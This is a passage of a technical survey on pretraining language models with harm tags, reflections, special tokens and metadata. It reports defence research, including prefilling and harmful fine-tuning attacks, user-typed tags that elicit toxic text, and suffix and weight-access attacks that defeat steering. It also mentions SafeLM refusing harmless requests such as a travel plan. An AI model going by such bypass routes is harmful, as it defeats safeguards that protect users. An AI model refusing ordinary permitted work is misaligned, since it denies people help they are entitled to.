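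The low attack success rates depend on post-training as well as pretraining. The attack that supplies an opening succeeded 65.5% of the time when reflections were only in pretraining, no better than with ordinary pretraining, and 17.7% of the time when they were only in post-training. A model seems to need examples of verdicts in its post-training data to keep writing them as an assistant. At every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the version with reflections in both stages had the lowest attack success rate.

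The reflections had little effect on general ability. The average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense was 46.8% with reflections and 47.6% without. A judge model rated 96.0% of the reflection-trained model's answers to harmless instructions as helpful, compared with 93.7% for ordinary pretraining and 88.7% for SafeLM. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style and an advertisement for nappies. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but their test may have missed it because it doesn't cover requests like the travel plan.

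Absolute rates from the two papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues tested their base models on the harmful openings published by Maini and colleagues and found an attack success rate of 9.9% with ordinary pretraining and 2.9% with reflections. Maini and colleagues reported 44.1% for their own standard base model. The models had different training data, and the judges may have been stricter in one paper than in the other.

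### When someone else controls the model

Li and colleagues also tested whether the protection survives fine-tuning. They first assumed that a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune it there. The company can then mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data. It can also add the opening marker of a reflection to the end of every prompt, so that the model has to begin its reply with a verdict.

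| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate with both precautions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 7% | 79.5% |

Without the precautions, the customer's data contains no verdicts, so the model learns to answer without writing one. Its habit of stopping after an unsafe verdict doesn't help if it writes no verdict. The hints didn't solve this problem, as the version with hints had an attack success rate of 33.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

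For comparison, the rates for ordinary pretraining and SafeLM rose above 75% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, even when the fine-tuning data included a few of each model's own post-training examples. Reflections therefore provide a strong defence while the company controls both fine-tuning and generation, but little or no protection against someone who downloads the weights and trains the model to be harmful.

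SafeBeam has a similar limit, since anyone with the weights can choose ordinary sampling. But it doesn't depend on the model writing the tag, because the decoder reads the tag's probability directly. A company that uses reflections could similarly insert the opening marker after every 100 words of a reply and read the probability of "Unsafe". Li and colleagues forced only the first verdict this way. Forcing the later ones might help when a model has stopped writing verdicts but can still tell safe from unsafe text.

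### Can a tag come before the harm it marks?

Li and colleagues object to Maini and colleagues' random placement of tags. A tag at a random position may come before the unsafe words, so it doesn't teach the model to judge what it has just read. In "Take the bus to her house and wait there with a knife", for example, a tag after "bus" follows nothing harmful. Li and colleagues argue that this is why random tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

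The objection holds for tags meant to judge a finished passage, but SafeBeam uses tags to predict whether a passage will become harmful. It chooses between continuations in the middle of a sentence, when the harmful words may not have appeared yet. A model that had seen tags only at the ends of harmful passages would give the tag almost no probability after "bus", so SafeBeam would have no useful signal for ranking the continuations. Early tags train the model to estimate, from the words so far, whether the passage will be tagged. A tag near the start of a passage is often unpredictable, though, so the estimate there is weak.

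Xhonneux and colleagues provide some evidence for varying the tag's position, although only from fine-tuning. They trained their models to predict the red flag token when harm had appeared or was about to appear, and compared them with a version that always put the token at the start of the reply. The two did about equally well when an attacker supplied the opening of a reply or sampled many replies to the same request. They differed after an attacker fine-tuned one of the models on about 100 harmful examples and the researchers then added back the red flag training, which they had stored as a separate set of weight changes. The token still detected harmful replies when its position varied, but the fixed position gave a much worse balance between detections and false alarms.

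Li and colleagues also tested SafeBeam. After SafeLM was fine-tuned on harmful answers, attacks on it still succeeded more than 60% of the time with SafeBeam. This may not be a fair test of random tags, because the model may have been trained without them. The group behind *Safety Pretraining* publicly released *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* under the name locuslab. Its description lists scoring, rewriting and refusal training, and its download name adds moral education, but neither mentions tags. If Li and colleagues tested that release and it was trained without tags, SafeBeam was ranking candidates by the probability of a token that the model had never learned.

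## Special tokens, ordinary words or a separate input

After choosing where to put the tag, the developer has to decide what it consists of. The table shows the fraudster's line with each form of tag.

| Form | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Special token | One new vocabulary item, followed by: Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. |
| Ordinary words | This is a harmful post. Post: Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. |
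| Separate input | The line stays as it is, and a second input marks the passage as harmful. |

### Where a tag gets its meaning

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every item in its vocabulary. A special token's embedding starts out random, and the model learns what the token means only from the passages that contain it. Maini and colleagues named theirs "potentially unsafe content", but the name only helps people. The model receives an index number, so any other name would work just as well.

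The words in "This is a toxic post" also occur in many other documents, such as warnings about bleach and complaints about bad bosses. The model learns what the words mean from those documents, and learns what kind of text follows the whole phrase from the tagged passages. At the start of pretraining, the phrase means nothing to the model, just like a new special token, so its advantage over the token develops as training goes on.

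That advantage probably matters little for a common tag. In the running example, the special token would appear in 40 million passages, which is plenty to learn from. Ordinary words have a clearer advantage when tags first appear late in training or mark a rare category of harm.

Ordinary words may also help with harms that the classifier misses. If no passage that encourages self-harm is tagged, the model can link a special token to such passages only through what they share with tagged ones. If the tag is the word "harmful", the model can also use what people have written about self-harm elsewhere. But a word's associations can mislead the model. "Toxic" describes mould and debt as well as abuse, and people sometimes call a post toxic merely because they disagree with it.

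Web text can also contain the tag by accident. If one passage in a million included the phrase, the corpus would hold 1,000 accidental uses against 40 million real tags, so the effect on training would be tiny. Special tokens have a similar problem, because software documentation and research papers sometimes spell out their names. A tokenizer that looks for special tokens in raw text would turn such a name into the real token. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents the training of a Tamil-first language model, reports that the developers switched this recognition off when they encoded pretraining documents, so that these names were split into ordinary tokens.

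### Who can type the tag and who can block it

A provider can take the same precaution with users' messages, so that typing the name of the harmful token produces ordinary tokens with no special effect.

If a tag is written in ordinary words, anyone can type it into a prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting their toxic label in front of a prompt would make the model write toxic text. Filtering out the exact wording would offer little protection, because a paraphrase might also work if the model has learned to connect the tag with the ordinary meaning of "toxic".

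Special tokens are also easier to block in the output. Korbak and colleagues blocked theirs by setting the token's probability to zero. A tag written in ordinary words may begin with "This", which no provider can ban, so the software would have to detect the complete phrase and then backtrack.

A single token also makes it simpler to read the tag as a warning. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that the provider checks the probability of their red flag token and removes the token before the user sees the reply. The provider can choose a cut-off for this probability or add a constant b to the token's score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Adding b multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, so b = 3 raises the odds about twentyfold and turns a probability of 1% into 17%. Xhonneux and colleagues preferred a cut-off because it was simpler.

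These advantages depend on the provider controlling the software. Someone who downloads the weights can insert any token they like.

### Score labels and sentences in 2023

In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues published the main pretraining comparison of tag wordings. They trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 96 million or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens. The text came from 15 collections, including web pages, books, news and code.

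One method put "toxicity: 0.1" in front of low-toxicity samples and "toxicity: 0.5" in front of toxic ones. The other put a sentence, which the researchers called an instruction, in front of each sample. For low-toxicity samples, the sentence was chosen at random from three, including "This is a non-toxic post" and a request to complete the text respectably. The sentences for toxic samples were similar. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary models and models on filtered data, in which clean samples replaced the toxic ones.

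They then gave each model about 100,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The table shows how far this share fell relative to ordinary pretraining, averaged over the four combinations of model size and training length.

| Method | No label before the prompt | Non-toxic label before the prompt |
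|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 17% | – |
| Score labels | 11% | 54% |
| Instructions | 8% | 61% |

The labels reduced toxicity less than filtering did unless the researchers also supplied a label at generation time. With the non-toxic instruction, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.35–0.37 to about 0.15. In a larger, 8.3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on five language tests hardly changed. Perspective API scored both the training data and the output, so the results may partly reflect its mistakes.

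The instructions seem to beat the scores by seven points, but they also covered more of the data. Both methods labelled 90% of the toxic samples, but the researchers added instructions to 90% of the low-toxicity samples and scores to only 50%.

Further runs in the paper allow a comparison of the wordings at equal coverage. These figures are for the 357-million-parameter model and the shorter training run, with the non-toxic label supplied.

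| Low-toxicity samples with a label | Reduction with scores | Reduction with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

Neither wording is consistently better. At 50% coverage, where all four combinations have results, the average reduction is 54% with scores and 56% with instructions. Most of the seven-point gap therefore seems to come from coverage. Scores did worse on a secondary measure, recognising offensive text. At 90% coverage, the model's average on four such tests fell from 50.6 to 47.6 with scores, compared with 50.2 with instructions. But these averages also varied by several points between other runs, and each figure comes from a single model.

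Another run used the exact scores, such as 0.01 or 0.67, in place of the two fixed values. It is one of the few pretraining experiments that compare graded and binary labels. The exact scores reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by only 7%, while the two fixed values reduced it by 36%. Splitting the same samples among dozens of numbers leaves fewer examples of each, which may explain the poor result. The paper doesn't report which number the researchers put in front of the prompts, and the 36% doesn't match the 49.8% in its main results for the same model. The run is therefore evidence against using raw decimals as tags, but it provides little evidence about a scale with five or six levels.

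Both of the main methods used ordinary text, so the comparison leaves out special tokens altogether.

### Tests of wording since then

Li, Chen and colleagues later repeated both methods with forum posts, and the warning sentence reduced toxicity slightly more than the toxicity rating did.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides evidence that a tag can be useful without a readable meaning. The method puts each document's web address in front of it during pretraining. Replacing the addresses with meaningless strings of letters and digits left the average benchmark score unchanged at 56.7. Apparently, documents from the same site only needed to share a label. However, the benchmarks measured general ability, and a harm tag also has to steer the text the model generates. One advantage of an unreadable label for steering is that users are unlikely to guess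 it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied a related use of special tokens. They fine-tuned a model on answers that combined dangerous advice with a harmless feature, such as being in German. They wanted the model to learn to answer in German without giving dangerous advice. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when a certain new token is present. During fine-tuning, they put the token in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and left it out of the tests. They chose a new token because it starts as a "blank slate" and because a developer can block it.

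The model trained with a mixture of explanatory documents gave harmful answers to 21% of questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and its average rate of bad behaviour on broader tests was 17%. Those rates were 49% and 41% for a model that saw the token's name spelled out in ordinary tokens and had no explanatory documents, so the words in the name alone were not enough to match the first model's results. Because the two models differed in both the documents and the form of the tag, the comparison doesn't show what the special token contributed.

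A plain-language system prompt did better than the special token. A model fine-tuned with a prompt describing an assistant that deliberately gives dangerous advice later gave less of that advice than the model fine-tuned with the token. It also kept more of the harmless features and did about equally well on the broader tests. Such a prompt uses ideas the model already has, which is a clear advantage late in training.

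The special token's meaning extended beyond its examples. Documents about deceptive AI systems, or about AI systems helping malicious users, also reduced risky medical and financial advice. But this benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. O'Brien and colleagues were trying to contain what a model learns in fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about marking harmful text in pretraining.

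None of these experiments compares a special token with a phrase on the same harmful passages. For pretraining from scratch, a special token seems the better default because a provider can easily block and read it. If the tags are introduced late in training, the developer could add documents that explain the token in ordinary words.

### Adding a token to an existing vocabulary

In pretraining from scratch, a special token's embedding starts untrained, like every other token's. A developer who adds a special token to an existing model has to choose starting values for its embedding, and poor values can disrupt the model's predictions.

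Many models use a token's embedding both to read the token and to score it as a possible next token. The score is the dot product of the embedding and the model's current internal state. If all the existing tokens scored far below zero, a new token with a random embedding close to zero would score about zero and take most of the probability.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Korbak and colleagues started the good and bad tokens at the average of all the existing embeddings, plus a little random noise. Leaving the noise aside, the new token's score is then the average of the other scores. Because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, in a vocabulary of n tokens

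p(new token) ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, this is at most 0.002%, so the new token hardly changes the other predictions. The noise gives the good and bad tokens slightly different starting points.

Even so, alignment and ability dropped noticeably over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning before recovering. One likely reason is that the model has to learn to predict a tag before every sentence. At a probability of 0.002%, each tag has a loss of at least 10.8. With sentences of 25 tokens, this would add about 0.4 to the average loss per token at the start. The researchers also reset the learning rate at this point, which may have caused part of the drop.

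The setback matters most in short runs. The 100 million tokens were about 6% of the 1.66-billion-token fine-tuning run, but a third of the 300-million-token one.

A developer can avoid enlarging the vocabulary by reserving spare tokens before pretraining. *Agaram 2.5B* lists 20 of them. Xhonneux and colleagues used one of the unused tokens that came with each of their chat models. However, pretraining lowers an unused token's probability at every position, so the token isn't quite neutral, and resetting its embedding to the average may still be worthwhile.

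### A control input that text cannot overwrite

Special tokens and phrases are in the same token sequence as the user's words, and enough text can outweigh them. In 2026, Castillo and colleagues published a design that keeps the labels outside that sequence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, and a smaller one with about 400 million parameters.

The labels describe what a passage is about. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The procedure for the larger model was:

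1. Divide each document into segments of 128 tokens, as counted by the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 (about 256 tokens in Mancelle's own vocabulary).
2. Run Gemma on each segment separately and record which of 65,536 features are active.
3. Discard unclear features and group similar ones, which leaves 844 units with a short description each.
4. For each segment, mark a sample of units as present and another as absent, usually a dozen or so of each.
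5. Feed these marks to an encoder, a separate network whose output the text-generating part can read but not change.

When the model generates text, it predicts the units of the next segment and uses those predictions as its labels. A developer steers the model by replacing some or all of these labels.

The model learns to rely on the labels only to the extent that they improve its predictions. Castillo and colleagues show that, for a segment Y, its context C and its labels F, the lowest loss the model can reach falls by the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C). This is the information that the labels give about the segment beyond what the context already gives. A binary harm tag can provide very little. In the running example, where 4% of passages are harmful, the limit is

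−0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 = 0.24 bits per passage

A 100-token passage contains roughly 330 bits of uncertainty at a typical loss of 2.3 nats per token. If the preceding text already shows that the passage is harmful, the tag provides even less than 0.24 bits. The experiments with good and bad tokens showed that binary tags work, but training only weakly pushes the model to follow a tag that contradicts the context.

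Castillo and colleagues strengthened the incentive by cutting documents at 15% of segment boundaries and joining the pieces to other documents. The context then often predicts the wrong continuation, while the labels remain correct. In an ablation at the 400-million scale, this made steering 12% stronger at the highest setting, with no loss of fluency. A developer could do the same with ordinary harm tags. For example, joining a harmless passage tagged as safe to a page from a fraud forum would train the model on a combination it otherwise never sees.

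### How well the separate input resists attack

To test steering, the researchers asked each model to include an unrelated concept, such as mortgages, in its answers to ordinary questions. A judge model rated the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. Human raters gave the same rating as the judge 60% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The attacks added text to the question to make the concept disappear from the answer. In one attack, a language model wrote up to eight suffixes and kept the best. In another, a model was trained with reinforcement learning to write the suffixes. The last attack optimised four artificial tokens, which requires access to the weights.

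The table gives the average rating. The starting values varied slightly between attacks, and those shown are from the first.

| How the model receives the concept | No attack | Written suffixes | Trained attacker | Artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input, Mancelle-3B | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Sentence in the prompt, Pythia fine-tuned to follow it | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
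| List of units in the prompt, Pythia fine-tuned to follow it | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Sentence in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B chat model | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The separate input lost the least under every attack. But ordinary sentences produced the strongest steering after fine-tuning and remained strongest after the attack with written suffixes. They also did better than the list of units, although that comparison favours them because the sentences had the same form in training and testing.

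Pythia is an older model of similar size that had no concept labels in pretraining, so the table mixes the effect of the separate input with the effect of early training. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained the smaller Mancelle, with 412 million parameters, and a conventional model with 399 million on the same documents. Mancelle scored 1.51 for concept and 0.85 for fluency. The conventional model's concept score was 0.76 with a sentence in the prompt and 0.93 after a small fine-tune for each concept, at slightly higher fluency. After the attacks, Mancelle's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, and no method on the conventional model exceeded 0.83.

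This is good evidence for the complete design, but not for the separate input alone, because the conventional model never saw the labels in pretraining. A model with the same labels written into its text as tokens might have done nearly as well.

### What it costs and what it could do for harm

The smaller Mancelle was weaker overall than the conventional model, scoring 0.154 against 0.221 on a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning and coding. It solved 1% of the programming problems, compared with 10% for the conventional model. Even a 286-million-parameter model without the encoder scored 0.213. At 3 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with Mancelle scoring 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute that gap to nearly ten passes over the same data. Repetition doesn't easily explain the gap between the small models, since the conventional one also trained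 on repeated documents.

Labelling took only 5–10% of the computing budget for the larger model because the researchers reused the labels on each pass through the text. They estimate that labelling would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining if the text had been new throughout. Labelling harm with a small classifier would take much less computation.

Castillo and colleagues did not design the units as harm tags, and they report no attack success rates on harmful requests. A unit for violence would be active in a news report as well as in a threat. Because Gemma reads each segment alone, the labels also miss harm that depends on earlier text. To control harm, a developer would have to add a unit based on harm scores, preferably from a classifier that reads the preceding text.

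The provider could then mark harm as absent for every segment of a reply. This would work like a safe tag that repeats automatically and that users can't type or cancel. In one encouraging experiment, reversing the signal for a concept steered the model away from it with less loss of fluency than the other methods. Describing in words what to avoid made the model write more about it, apparently because the software that turned descriptions into units captured the topic but not the negation.

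The protection also has gaps. In the attacks, the chosen units completely replaced the model's own predictions, but if a provider fixed only the harm unit, a user's text could still influence the others. Castillo and colleagues expect deliberate manipulation to require access to the weights. Someone with that access can also bypass the input by subtracting a concept's direction from the model's activations, which removed up to 39% of the concept score while preserving at least 80% of the fluency.

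Researchers could test whether the separate input is worth adding by pretraining two models with identical harm labels, one using a separate encoder and the other using special tokens in the text, and running the same attacks on both.

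## What pretraining with web addresses and quality scores shows

Researchers have run few pretraining experiments with harm tags, and most of those changed several things at once. They have tested other labels more carefully through metadata conditioning, which means pretraining a model on documents accompanied by facts about them, such as the web address, the topic or a quality score. These labels usually come before the text, so the results suggest how a harm tag in the same position would behave. The comparison is imperfect because a web address is nearly always correct and can take a huge number of values, while a harm tag comes from a fallible classifier and often has only one or two possible values. Most of the experiments also measured general ability, not harm.

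### Training with web addresses, then without them

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the source site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, not the address. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, they used plain documents so that the model would also work without addresses.

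The table gives average scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. The prompts contained five worked examples and no address.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary pretraining | Addresses, then cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

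The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding addresses reduced the data needed by a third, even though the gains in score look small. Each score comes from a single run. Repeating the last tenth of one ordinary run on different data changed the average by only about 0.1, though full runs would probably vary more.

The researchers also varied the amount of plain text and its place in training, again with 1.6 billion parameters.

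| Training data | Average score without addresses |
|---|---|
| Plain documents only | 55.7 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 |
| 90% with addresses and 10% plain, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| 90% with addresses, then 10% plain | 56.7 |
| 80% with addresses, then 20% plain | 56.8 |
| 70% with addresses, then 30% plain | 56.2 |

A model trained only on documents with their web addresses lost more than five points, on average across ten tests, when the address was missing. Two of the tests account for about three quarters of the loss, and on one of them, a set of common-sense questions, the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. Including a small amount of text without addresses at any point in training prevented this loss.

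The case for ending training on plain text is weaker. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, repeated the comparison with different data and test software. Their model with a plain-text cooldown scored 46.7, the same as ordinary pretraining, while a model trained with plain documents mixed in throughout scored 47.8.

For harm tags, the warning applies to schemes that tag every passage as safe or harmful. If only harmful text gets a tag, the model trains mostly on untagged text.

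With that kind of scheme, a cooldown could make things worse. In the running example, the last 10% of training would contain 4 million harmful passages, all untagged, whereas the low-threshold classifier would have missed only 3.6 million in the whole earlier stage. The harmful share of untagged text would rise from 0.4% to 4%, and the model would learn that a missing tag no longer means the text is safe. A developer who wants a cooldown should therefore remove the harmful passages from it.

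Addresses still affected the model's performance after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and put it in the prompt. This raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's address in the prompt and 53.6 with 4chan's. If harm tags last as well as addresses, a safe tag would still work after a cooldown of 16 billion tokens, but so would a harmful tag typed by a user.

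### Less toxic text after a Wikipedia address

Gao and colleagues measured harm in one experiment. They had each model write 4,096 short texts from an empty prompt and another 4,096 after Wikipedia's address, then scored the texts with Detoxify, the classifier Korbak and colleagues had used. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, and lowered it further for the model trained with addresses. The researchers describe the total reduction, from the ordinary model without the address to the address-trained model with it, as "several-fold".

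This is the metadata result closest to a harm tag, since a label in front of the text made the output less toxic even after a cooldown. However, a Wikipedia address changes the subject as well as the tone. Encyclopedia articles contain few insults, so a model can write less toxic text after the address without learning anything about toxicity. The model also received no prompt other than the address, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label would still reduce toxicity with a hostile prompt.

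### Why detailed labels helped more than coarse ones

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared detailed and coarse versions of the same information. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They included a label in the loss only when it came after the text, so the model learned to predict only those labels. The table shows average scores on nine tests.

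| Label | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | One per page | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Detailed quality score | About 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Detailed topic and format | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Among labels placed before the text, only the detailed ones sped up training. With web addresses or detailed quality scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion, and with detailed topics it needed 80 billion. Among labels placed after the text, detailed topics and the coarse quality score did best, and both matched the ordinary model after 80 billion tokens.

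The coarse quality score is the label most similar to a binary harm tag, because both are classifier outputs with very few possible values. Placing the score before the text didn't help, and one likely reason is that it contains so little information. A label with three values provides at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, about a whole document, and the harm tag in the running example provides at most 0.24 bits per passage, so neither makes the text much easier to predict.

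A label after the text can also help because the model has to keep track of what the whole document was like to predict it. That practice may be useful even when the label is simple. If so, a harmfulness label after each passage is more likely to improve general ability than one before it.

Too much detail in the scores can weaken this effect. The model trained to predict detailed quality scores predicted them accurately, but its activations revealed less about a document's topic than those of the model trained on coarse scores. The researchers suspect that it learned the scoring task at the expense of other skills. This is a reason to be cautious about training a model to predict finely graded harm scores after each passage.

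The amount of detail doesn't fully explain these results. The 576 combinations of topic and format had no effect when placed before the text, while about 26 quality scores helped. Adding the same five new tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1, although they carried no information about the document. The differences are small, and the researchers averaged three runs only for the setups that beat ordinary pretraining.

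In other studies, coarse labels placed before the text helped less than specific ones, but they still helped. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with its ending, such as "org", the average score was 56.2, about halfway between the scores for ordinary pretraining and full site names. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on news articles with their web address, country and continent. The address alone gave nearly the full benefit in predicting new articles, while the country or continent alone gave less.

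From these results, a binary harm tag in front of the text probably won't make a model learn faster. But that isn't its purpose, and a label can steer a model without speeding up its training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found this with coarse topic labels. They strengthened the steering by running the model twice for each word, once with the label and once without, and exaggerating the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

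Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary generation with the label, and a higher γ strengthens the label's effect. A judge model rated continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10. With the label "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article" and γ = 1.5, the rating of the model trained on such labels rose from 8.01 to 9.07, while an ordinary model's rating stayed roughly the same.

The label "Quality Score: 5" was less dependable. It raised the trained model's rating on health prompts from 8.20 to 8.69, but on history prompts it raised the ordinary model's rating more. This result is relevant to harm tags because they also rate a text instead of naming its subject.

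A developer could apply the same formula to a safe tag. Suppose the model is choosing between a harmful word and a harmless one, and the safe tag lowers the harmful word's probability from 45% to 5%. Setting γ = 1.5 would lower it further, to about 1.3%. But exaggerating a label's effect can distort the content. Given a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

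### Guessing a missing label from a short prompt

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied missing labels with artificial languages, where the correct label is always known. A program built each sentence in five steps and used one of two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. Five binary labels recorded these choices.

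The researchers trained models with none, one, three or all five labels in front of the sentences and hid the labels on half of the training sentences. As with the web addresses, the loss did not cover the labels. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, without labels, and measured how often the completed sentence was grammatical.

| Labels shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
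|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with three or five labels almost always failed on five-token prompts. Those trained with one or three labels did better than the model trained without labels once the prompt reached 25 tokens. Similarly, linear probes on the activations of the models with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance after five tokens, but the gap to the unlabelled model had largely closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

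In the weighted average that Castillo and colleagues use, a model that isn't given the labels has to infer them from the text. Training with the labels before the text improves the model's predictions for each grammar but does little to teach it to infer which grammar it is seeing. The model therefore benefits from this training when a long prompt makes the labels obvious, but with a short prompt it has to rely on a poor estimate of them.

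On text without labels, all the models had almost the same next-token loss, even at the fifth token, where it was 0.8867 for the model trained with no labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with five. This fits the explanation awkwardly, because a model that is much worse at guessing the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next token. Higuchi and colleagues argue that better predictions within each grammar make up for the worse guesses, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position they tested. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

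On real text the effect is milder. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that training with web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none. Most of the benefit disappeared with the shorter prompts, but performance did not collapse. Even a prompt with no examples contained a full question, though, which may give the model more information than five tokens of an artificial language.

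The pattern also holds for longer passages. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues probed their models after up to 100 tokens of a document, they could recover its topic, quality and author better from the models trained with labels than from the ordinary one. Sam and colleagues found that models trained with harm tags separate safe and harmful text more clearly, and this result may also depend on how much text the probe is given.

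### A harm-tagged model and a short untagged request

Suppose a developer puts a safe or harmful tag in front of every passage and leaves the tags out of the loss. A user then asks, with no tag, "How do I get the code off her phone?" The question could come from a fraudster or someone helping a parent. Say harmful text follows such openings 60% of the time. A model that has not learned to predict the label from a few words may instead use the overall rate of harmful text, 4%.

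If a harmful next word again has a probability of 0.5 in harmful text and 0.01 in safe text, the model gives it this probability:

| Estimated chance of harmful text | Probability of the harmful word |
|---|---|
| 60%, from a good reading of the request | 0.30 |
| 4%, from the overall rate | 0.03 |

The poor estimate makes the model less likely to begin with the harmful word, but the model also fails to detect that the request is suspicious, and it can't refuse without detecting this. As the conversation gets longer, the estimate improves and the model becomes more likely to predict the fraud. For an innocent request, the model overestimates the probability of the harmful word. If harmful text follows only 0.1% of the time, the word should have a probability of about 0.01, but the model gives it 0.03.

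Results from the artificial languages suggest that this problem is small for a binary tag. The model trained with one binary label completed 80% of the five-token prompts, compared with 81% for the model trained without labels. But that label split the sentences evenly, and a harm tag that separates 4% of passages from the rest may behave differently.

The developer can also avoid much of the problem by keeping the tags in the loss. The model then has to predict each tag from the text before it, which is the practice it would otherwise miss. This works for tags inside or after the text and for a tag in front of a later passage in the same document, but not for a single tag at the top, because there is no text before it to predict it from.

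*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose developers changed this setting during training. Each training example began with labels for its content type, language, domain and source. The developers included these labels in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then excluded them on the hypothesis that the model had already learned to use them. This shows that developers use metadata at scale, but not how much it helped. Making the same change with harm tags could weaken the warning that SafeBeam relies on.

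Another solution is to supply the label with every request, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 1,700 pairs of questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both countries.

| Country and continent in the prompt | Metadata in pretraining | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
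|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.8% | 24.1% |

Without the country in the prompt, the two questions in a pair are identical, so the rate is zero by design. Most of the effect came from naming the country in the prompt, and pretraining with metadata added two or three points. A harm tag written in ordinary words might similarly have some effect on a model that never trained with it, but a special token would have none.

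A model can also learn to rely too heavily on a supplied label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of common-sense questions. An instruction to ignore the note made no difference in the two models they tested it on. The effect was just as strong when a nonsense word replaced "Reward".

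Without the note, the models still answered 72–78% of the common-sense questions correctly, so testing them on those questions alone would not have shown how much they relied on it. But their accuracy on mathematics problems fell to 32–41%, compared with 81–87% for models trained with a note that was right only half the time.

A harm tag should produce much weaker reliance than this, because it gives only weak evidence about the next words, whereas the note contained the answer. The classifier's mistakes should also encourage the model to keep using the text, and Jia and Wu found that models followed the note less when it had been less reliable in training. Some reliance is useful if the provider always supplies the safe tag, since the tag has to outweigh a hostile prompt. But it becomes dangerous if a classifier chooses the tag for each request, because the model may follow a mistaken safe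 tag even when the request is obviously harmful. Testing the same requests with the right tag, the wrong tag and no tag would show how much the model depends on the tag.

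## How much of the data to tag

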